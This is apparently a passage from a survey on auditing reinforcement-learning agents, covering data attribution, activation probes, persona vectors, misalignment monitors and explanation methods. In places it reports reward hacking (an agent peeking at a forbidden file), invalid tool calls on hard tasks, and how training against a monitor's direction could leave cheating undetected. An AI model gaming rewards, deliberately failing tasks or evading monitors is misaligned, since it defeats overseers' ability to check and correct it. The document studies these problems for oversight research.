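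How small the step size must be depends on the length of training. With a constant step size, doubling the number of remaining rounds quadruples the bound on the gap. For example, with c = 0.1, a step size of 0.001, 1,000 remaining rounds and the final policy as the measured behaviour, the bound is 62.5, while the replay influence is at most 0.0025. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the gap is tiny, though it may be.

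### Influence within one training round

Real reinforcement learning agents have far more than one adjustable number. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the feedback problem by restricting the question to a single round of training. It studies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between gathering a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. The data are fixed within each round, so TracIn applies.

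Each record in the batch contains a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average in that state. PPO makes actions with positive estimates more likely and actions with negative ones less likely. The researchers measured each record's influence on either the probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the agent's total reward.

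The records that most harmed learning tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, they included moves away from the goal with positive estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. Better estimates, averaged over many trajectories, showed that many of the most harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors.

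To test the influence scores, Hu and colleagues deleted records with negative influence, restarted from the same policy and trained on the rest. This mostly improved the agent, while deleting a similar number at random mostly made it worse. With a version of this filter applied in every round, the agent matched standard training in 20–67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. Wrong advantages may not fully explain why the records were harmful, though. A simpler filter based only on them worked about as well in FrozenLake but failed in MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, where the advantages were also harder to check.

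The method is partly circular, because its stand-in for total reward uses the same advantage estimates that may be wrong. The researchers argue that errors in single records matter little in the aggregate as long as training is making progress. When performance dipped in a simulated highway task, the scores became unreliable and filtering did not help. This is a problem for auditors, who often want to explain a stretch of training that went wrong.

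The same method showed a behaviour forming in three phases. In the highway task, Hu and colleagues followed how the agent learned to slow down when close behind another car:

1. Early on, the most influential records simply paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, in almost any traffic situation.
2. Later, the most influential records came from situations like the target one, in which the agent was tailing a car.
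3. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and noise dominated the ranking.

They confirmed the middle phase by measuring whether records with similar states had similar influence, and found the same pattern in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm. If other behaviours form this way, an examiner who has only the last round's data will mostly find noise, because the records that produced the behaviour are in earlier rounds. To score those records, she also needs the checkpoints from those rounds.

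Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A record that helps in its own round may do harm later, or the reverse.

### Influence across rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Some experiences that stabilised the craft looked harmful within one round but improved the agent over several. The paper's method, also called RL-IF, estimates how removing an experience would change the policy many updates later, including through its effect on the data the agent gathers.

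If Δ is the shift in the weights caused by the removal, RL-IF carries it through each later update by the rule

Δ_new = A Δ_previous + B Δ_start.

The matrix A describes how the update enlarges, shrinks or redirects an existing shift when the data stay the same. TracIn leaves out this optimisation effect. Δ_start is the shift at the start of the round, when the agent gathers new data. The shift changes those data, and B describes how that change alters the update, which is the sampling effect. Setting B to zero gives a version that takes less compute and answers the replay question.

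Liu and colleagues tested the scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, by removing 100 random groups of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of PPO. They retrained 32 times without each group, letting the changed policy gather fresh data, and compared the predicted ranking of the groups' effects with the actual ranking. In FrozenLake, they removed single experiences instead. All the figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, but the FrozenLake column uses a different test and is not comparable with the others.

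| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

Following the shift through later updates clearly helped on the walking robots, but adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. The full method did best in FrozenLake, though the evidence there is weaker than it looks from the scores, because the optimisation-only score had a standard error of 0.161.

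### Do the experiments contradict the theory?

Small learning steps largely explain why leaving out the agent's influence on its own data did almost no harm with the walking robots, a result that at first seems to contradict Rege. The learning rate was 0.0001 on Ant and HalfCheetah and fifty times larger, 0.005, in FrozenLake, and the sampling effect seemed to matter only in FrozenLake. The version of PPO in these tests also penalises large changes to the policy. Liu and colleagues derive a bound in which the sampling effect stays a modest correction when learning rates are small and shrink from round to round. An agent that must keep adapting at a steady rate does not meet that condition.

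Rege's small-step theorem suggests the same conclusion, but it does not cover these robots because it concerns a bandit with one adjustable number. In a neural network, thousands of tiny updates can add up to a large change in the policy, so a learning rate of 0.0001 does not by itself show that the policy changed little.

The test's short length is a poorer explanation, because the bandit also has only two rounds and its answers have opposite signs. Two rounds are enough for a large discrepancy if the step is large. The short test does limit how far the result extends, because the data had only one chance to respond to the removal. Liu and colleagues also compared scores with retraining over as many as five rounds, but they froze the later data, so that comparison cannot detect a growing sampling effect. Composer, by comparison, goes through more than thirty training cycles in a week.

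RL-IF also estimates only part of the sampling effect. A changed policy takes different actions in the same states and also reaches different states, but for practical reasons the method's sampling term uses only the change in action probabilities at the recorded states. If much of the real effect came from reaching new states, both versions of RL-IF would leave it out and score about equally. Their low correlations on Ant, around 0.19, are consistent with this, although noise in the retraining runs could also explain them.

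The results are compatible, but they do not establish that replay is safe for agents in general. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant. For short stretches of training in which the policy changes little, replay scores are a reasonable way to find experiences worth examining. A claim that an experience caused a habit weeks later needs a stronger test, in which the auditor restarts from the checkpoint before the experience, trains several copies with it and several without it, and lets each copy gather its own data. This is possible in a simulator, though it takes a lot of compute. Testing an agent like Composer this way would mean serving the altered copies to real users.

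## Following what changes inside the network during training

Data attribution starts from an experience and estimates its effect. An examiner with several checkpoints can also work backwards from a capacity or tendency by finding when it first appeared. If Monday's checkpoint of a coding agent lacks a habit and Tuesday's has it, the updates in between are the first place to look for the cause, although earlier training may have made the change possible.

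The methods below use a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute in turning an input into an output, to find when such changes happen. Each method runs the same inputs through several checkpoints and compares the results.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The approach goes back to McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and estimates both the best moves and the likely result. The researchers traced what this network knew at different points in training:

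1. They saved checkpoints over a million training steps.
2. They defined each concept as a function c that ordinary code can compute from a position, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.
3. They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through each checkpoint and recorded the activations z of each layer, 16,384 numbers per position.
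4. They fitted a probe, g(z) = w·z + b, to predict the concept from the activations. A penalty kept most of the weights w at zero, so that the probe could do little computing of its own.
5. They scored the probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)², where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

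Repeating this for every layer and checkpoint shows when and where in the network a concept becomes readable. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was barely readable for the first 16,000 training steps. By step 64,000, its r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Many other concepts began to rise around step 32,000, and AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. A second training run gave similar results.

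McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained probes on the raw board to measure how much the network's computation had added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, which tested whether a probe could fit arbitrary targets.

Using the same human games for every checkpoint also avoided a problem specific to agents. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that two checkpoints given the same task take different actions and so end up in different situations. If each checkpoint had played its own games, the activations might have changed only because the positions did.

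### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has defined. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needed no such list. They studied language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, they computed

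δ = h_after − h_before,

where h is the activation in the middle layer, and averaged δ over 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

They then interpreted the average difference in two ways. They translated it into the words it most resembles, and they added multiples of it to the model's activations while the model generated text, a technique called steering. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they translated its activation difference on random web text, the resulting words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

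The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave these clues to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to the models from before and after fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. A control agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

These results come from unusually favourable cases, because every training example concerned the same narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the grade for identifying the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. An agent like Composer learns from varied requests, so it may change a great deal without leaving such a clear trace.

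A raw difference also includes changes that have little to do with the trait being trained. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned for a different trait, all shifted partly in the same direction. This common direction accounted for about half the length of each shift. Models trained for opposite traits did not shift in opposite directions.

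### Following a trait with persona vectors

To follow a particular trait, researchers can first find the direction in activation space that stands for it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced such directions, called persona vectors, in a 2025 paper from Anthropic. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Describe the trait in words, for example sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.
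2. Write some prompts that bring the trait out and others that suppress it, and have the model answer questions under both.
3. Have a second model score the answers, and keep only coherent ones that clearly show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations within each group and subtract: v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h with its opposite).

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 published checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The traits may have begun to form earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent answers. The vector for "evil" reached nearly its full effect early, while the one for humour still barely worked by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished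 assistant. The researchers compared steering effects with those of random and shuffled vectors.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used similar directions to detect a harmful change. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At checkpoint k, the drift along trait direction d (scaled to length 1) is

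Δs_k = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d,

where h̄ is the average activation over 115 neutral prompts. A statistical model, fitted to labelled checkpoints from other fine-tuning runs, converted the seven drifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The test covered 468 new checkpoints, 217 of which gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

| Signal used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones |
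|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions, so the choice of traits mattered. As another control, the researchers trained each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on harmless answers sometimes caused drift more than half as large as training on dangerous ones, but the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

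The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the misaligned answers passed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and on one larger model it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it. They did not test reinforcement learning.

A fixed direction makes checkpoints easy to compare, but training may change how the network represents the trait. The first OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction) with the final ones. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a new probe at every checkpoint.

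It is unclear how well fixed directions survive reinforcement learning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an early run in which probes still worked after reinforcement learning, but the models' activations had hardly changed, so the run was not a real test of the probes.

### Learning in stages

Checkpoints often show that a network changes little for long periods and then shifts suddenly, a pattern called stagewise development. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for example, a network trained on an artificial language first used only the statistics of neighbouring words and later developed deeper structure.

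The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex the network's current solution is. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the local minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the range of such settings shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the weights don't need to be set precisely.

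Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this idea to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret G, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's expected return. For an idealised learner, they proved that after n episodes the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

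nG + λ ln n.

The first term grows faster, so the learner may start with a simple, mediocre policy and later switch to a better, more complex one. For example, if the better policy's regret is 0.1 lower and its λ is 100 higher, the switch comes when n/ln n = 1,000, or after about 9,100 episodes.

The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the optimal return from its starting point, which excludes many environments where luck affects the return. Networks trained in the ordinary way also differ from the idealised learner, so the researchers tested the prediction on one. A simulated mouse had to find cheese on a grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The table gives the average estimate of λ over 25 training runs.

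| Stage | What the mouse did | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Went to the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it lay on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose. The second stage shows why an auditor should care about stages. A test that always put the cheese in the corner could not distinguish a mouse seeking the corner from one seeking the cheese.

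The coefficient can show that the solution has changed, but not what the agent has learned. It also drifted down late in the third stage, although the policy hardly changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have mostly matched such signals to known events after training, and that nobody has yet shown that the signals can predict a transition.

### From "readable" to "used"

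A probe may succeed even if the network never uses the concept. For example, a probe may detect from AlphaZero's activations that a queen is open to capture, but later layers may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something else that usually accompanies an exposed queen. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation. Their controls rule out some trivial explanations for a probe's success, but they cannot show that the concept influences a move.

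Answering this objection requires changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Steering does this by adding a direction to the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding activation along a persona vector induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. Adding a direction shows that it can affect the model's behaviour, but not that the model relied on it in normal operation.

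Minder and colleagues tested that reliance by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, so they had been using the difference. Two of the three predicted unrelated text better, which suggests that the difference was a form of overfitting. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement along differences between random pairs of activations from chat text, and this mostly had little effect.

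In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, on 13 checkpoints together so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. A feature's drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first.

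The features that grew the most were related to formatting, such as line breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. When the researchers added these features to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the fully trained model. Adding random directions did not have this effect. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the apparent gain in mathematics at this stage came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

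A separate set of arithmetic features showed the opposite pattern. Removing them substantially reduced the model's accuracy, while removing comparable formatting or random features had almost no effect. But adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. The features were therefore necessary for arithmetic but not sufficient, and an examiner who had only tried adding them might have wrongly dismissed them.

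McGrath and colleagues point out that interventions have a weakness too, because they can push a network into states that never occur naturally, where its behaviour may be meaningless. Minder and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their third model, where replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

Researchers can also intervene in training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an agent could earn full reward on a number puzzle by peeking at a forbidden file. Penalizing high readings on an internal direction stopped almost all the peeking within about ten updates, while honest solutions increased. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the penalty makes it less useful for auditing. Once training rewards a low reading, a low reading could mean either that the agent has stopped cheating or that it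 now cheats in a way the direction no longer captures.

### What these methods miss

Probes and persona vectors can miss a change that nobody thought to look for. For example, nobody had a reason to build a probe for Composer's invalid tool calls until Cursor discovered them. Failing to find a direction for a trait also does not show that the trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some trait directions, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover one.

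Activation differences and sparse autoencoders don't require a list of traits, but their results depend on the inputs the examiner chooses. A habit that appears only in response to a rare request may leave the activations on ordinary text almost unchanged. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind.

All these methods can also miss changes stored outside the weights. Suppose a coding assistant saves a note that its user prefers to skip tests, and then starts skipping them. If an examiner runs the same prompts through the model from before and after the note was saved, but leaves the note out, the activations will be identical. To see the change, she has to save the agent's memory and standing prompts with each checkpoint and load them before comparing. If the agent stores a skill as a program, the comparison will still miss part of it, because the program's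 steps run outside the network and produce no activations.

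## Explaining what a trained policy does

Probes and persona vectors describe a network's internals. Other methods explain the policy's behavior at a single checkpoint, such as why a driving agent braked or what would have made it drive on. A passenger or a regulator is more likely to ask about this behavior than about the internals.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gives each named part of the reward its own action value. Suppose a driving agent has learned these values for one situation on the road:

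| Action | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Drive on | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The agent brakes because braking has a total score of 6, compared with 5 for the alternative. It gains 3 points for safety and loses 2 for speed. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, also define a shorter explanation for rewards with many parts. It lists only the largest advantages, and only as many as are needed to outweigh all the disadvantages together. If braking were also 0.5 points better for comfort, the shorter explanation would leave comfort out, because the safety gain alone outweighs the loss of speed.

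These explanations depend on how the agent learned the values. An older training method, HRA, updates each part as if all later actions would serve that part alone. In a small grid world containing gold and treasure, it produced an agent that stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The separate values explain this behavior, since taking the treasure would have ended the episode and the value for gold included gold that the agent might still collect if the episode continued. The agent did choose its actions by adding up these values, so they explained its decision faithfully, but they did not correctly predict what it would earn.

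Juozapaitis and colleagues avoided this by updating every part using the action the agent as a whole prefers. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, a network version also reached almost no error. Its explanations were less accurate earlier in training, which is a drawback for an agent that never stops learning.

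### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an input image by how strongly they affect the policy's output. Gradient maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Perturbation maps blur one region at a time, and object maps mask whole objects. Some agents have attention layers, whose weights can serve as a map.

All these maps show how the output responds to pixels, but researchers have often drawn broader conclusions from them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence.

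They then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image. One concerned Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, the saliency map highlights the tunnel, and observers conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

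In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Enemies also did not become more salient as they came closer, although the maps had given that impression.

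The maps may have been right about the pixels in all three cases, but it was a mistake to infer from them what the agent had learned. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did change, but some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before. A map that passes this test depends on the weights, but it may still not be faithful to how the network reaches its output.

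*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds that researchers don't agree on what saliency maps are for, and criticises the usual faithfulness metrics for neglecting contrasts, such as why a classifier chose "husky" over "Shih-tzu". Questions about an agent's behaviour are often about such contrasts. For example, a passenger wants to know why a self-driving car braked instead of driving on.

### Counterfactual explanations

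A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently, for example: "the car would have driven on if the pedestrian had been on the pavement". Formally, if the policy chooses action a in state s, the task is to find a state s′ as close to s as possible in which it chooses another action, a′. (The counterfactuals of data attribution change the agent's past experience. These change its present situation.)

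One way to find s′ is to generate it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) sorts game images into groups by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a network to turn an image from one group into a realistic image from another while changing as little as possible. Anyone with access to the agent can check the new image by feeding it to the agent. Across five agents playing Pacman and Space Invaders, the agent took the intended action in only 46–70% of cases. With an earlier method, it did so in 17–28%. A user shown an unchecked image would therefore often have received a false explanation.

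The other way is to search among states that the agent could reach. RACCER does this by trying out sequences of actions in the environment. It ranks states higher if they are few steps away, if the agent's own policy would probably lead to them, and if the actions reach them reliably despite chance. One variant, Advance, searches for future changes that would alter the decision, and another, Rewind, for changes in the recent past.

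*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four explanation methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent moved bikes between five stations to prevent shortages, and the researchers asked for explanations of 100 of its decisions.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Possible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
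| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Each method found an explanation for 99% of the decisions. But 18% of the generated states were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The generated states also differed from the real ones in about 26 of 38 features, compared with about 12 for the original RACCER. With so many changes at once, a user can hardly tell which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

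### Summaries of critical moments

Summaries that pick out the states where the agent's action values differ most can miss the states an examiner most needs to see. If the agent does not recognise a danger, its action values there may be nearly equal, so the summary will leave that state out.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which identifies an agent's critical steps by their effect on the final reward. It trains a second network to replace the agent's action with a random one as often as possible without affecting that reward. The critical steps are those where a random action would lower the reward.

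Researchers usually test an explanation's fidelity by disturbing the moments it marks as critical and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from disturbing other moments. Cheng and colleagues note that the same test works for features and training data. As with interventions on activations, the disturbance can put the agent in situations it has never encountered, which may account for some of the drop.

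### Extracting a decision tree

Saulières counts 34 works that imitate an opaque policy with something readable, half of them with decision trees. The best-known method is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*:

1. Let the trained network play, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records, sampling each state in proportion to V(s) − min_a Q(s,a). This is the difference between the state's value V(s) under the network's policy and the value of the worst possible action.
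3. Let the tree play. Add the states it reaches to the records, with the action that the network would have taken in each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that does best on validation.

Step 3 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network would never get into. Step 2 makes the tree concentrate on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, which keeps it small. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score at Atari Pong, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

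Some properties that are very hard to prove about a neural network can be proved about a small decision tree. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball off the bottom of the screen. Their tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests. Because the ball and paddle follow linear equations within each region of the state space, the claim "a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps" can be written as a formula, which a solver can search for exceptions.

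The solver found a way for the controller to lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two separate repairs, adding a node to the tree and lengthening the paddle, and proved that the controller never loses with either one. Each check took under five seconds.

The original network did not fail in that case, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. The proof applies only to the tree, so a developer who deploys the network and offers the tree as an explanation has proved nothing about the agent in use. The developer could deploy the tree instead, though it sometimes performs slightly worse. On a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189.

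The tree may not explain the network well either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees. In Atari Pong, the tree receives seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity, while the network it imitates receives images. The tree therefore cannot show how the network finds the ball in an image.

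### Tests without an answer key

Researchers can check written explanations in a similar way. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model describes the policy in words, and the framework converts the description into rules. Researchers can then run the rules in the environment and measure how often they match the agent's actions and how well they perform. This test exposes descriptions that get the behaviour wrong, but it can't detect when a description predicts the right actions for the wrong reasons, because nobody knows what actually determines the network's actions.

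Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want to test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings are known. They rebuilt the Atari games console in software that supports gradient-based methods. It reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. A researcher could use a saliency method to find which byte of a game's program produced a certain pixel, then check the answer. Maier and colleagues have not yet scored any methods this way. A method that scored well on this engineered console might still fail on a policy that a network learned.

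Another approach is to measure whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to give an AI coding agent a deliberately broken learning agent and one explanation method. The fault might be a discount factor of 0.3 where 0.99 was right, or a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. They will score the method by how well the repaired agent performs, compared with agents repaired without any explanation method. This comparison is essential because they cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which no explanation method did better than having no explanation. The paper gives the design but no results.

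### What people learn from the explanations

Few researchers test explanations on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included user studies. For their own study, they trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to identify which of the four goals each agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

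| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for every goal. The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because that was the only agent that predicted negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People also could not tell when an explanation had not helped them. They rated their understanding of the verbal descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos. When they felt confident or very confident about an answer based on a saliency map, they were right 24% of the time.

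Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, so better instructions might have raised the scores. The best explanation was footage of the agent playing in a similar situation, but the study had no group that watched ordinary footage, so it cannot show whether selecting a similar situation helped.

Counterfactuals have done better in some studies. Rachum and colleagues report an experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified this flaw from 57% to 90%. The flaw was fairly easy to spot because the ship stayed the same in the images while other objects changed.

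Huber and colleagues gave participants a harder task, which was to look at five situations from each of three Pacman agents and say which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants who also saw GANterfactual-RL images scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the original situations. The groups had only 23 and 30 people, but the difference was statistically significant.

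Participants then chose which agent should play for them, first to score points and then to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices, so better understanding did not lead to better-calibrated trust. The researchers suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by hunting ghosts, but people tend to assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Participants who saw counterfactuals were also no more satisfied with their explanations, although they had learned more from them.

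Explanations can also help people predict what several agents will do together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), users correctly answered significantly more questions about upcoming tasks with the paper's explanations than with a baseline explanation. The paper's explanations included how the agents depended on one another, which the baseline left out.

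These results favour explanations that show what the agent will do next, or what would change its decision.

### Why an explanation expires

Each of these explanations describes one checkpoint. Suppose the driving agent keeps learning, and its safety gain from braking falls from 3 to 2.1 while the speed penalty stays at 2. The agent still brakes, so an observer sees no change, but its margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. If the safety gain then falls to 1.9, the agent drives on, and the old explanation accounts for a decision the agent would no longer make.

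Saliency maps change during learning too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on Atari agents whose maps grew more like the gaze of human players as the agents improved. Even the successful videos in the Ms. Pacman study could go out of date, because a clip from training may show a policy the agent no longer follows.

Re-explaining an agent requires the new checkpoint and, for most methods, an environment in which to run it. The work differs by method:

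| Method | What to repeat after an update |
|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Read the new values, after checking that they match what the agent earns |
| Saliency map | Recompute the map, and repeat the experiments that supported its interpretation |
| Counterfactuals | Retrain the generator or search again |
| Summary | Let the new policy play and select new moments |
| Decision tree | Extract a new tree and rerun the proofs |

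The bike-sharing times show that the choice of method depends on how often the policy is updated. A generator that takes 16 hours to train saves time over RACCER-Advance only if it produces more than about 1,500 explanations before the next update. If Composer's five-hour cycle applied, the generator would be three versions out of date by the time it finished training. A search needs no preparation, but 100 explanations at 35 seconds each would take almost an hour for every version.

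An examiner could save work by testing old explanations before replacing them. To test a stored counterfactual, she only has to run the new policy on s and s′ and check whether it still chooses a and a′. To test a tree, she can measure how often it agrees with the new policy in the states that policy visits. An explanation that fails is out of date, but passing is weaker evidence, because the agent may have learned new behavior in situations that none of the stored explanations cover.

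## The agent's own account of what it has learned

An examiner has to recompute saliency maps and decision trees after every update. If the agent runs on a language model, she can also ask it why it acted and how training has changed it. Asking takes seconds for each new version and needs no access to the weights.

Such an agent can give three kinds of account. Composer could have given all of them in the period when it made invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail:

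- **Reasoning written before acting.** Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Composer might have written that the task looked too hard, and then made the broken call.
- **A justification given afterwards.** A user asks why the call was invalid, and the model composes a reply.
- **A description of a learned disposition.** Someone asks whether the model tends to make invalid calls, and on which tasks.

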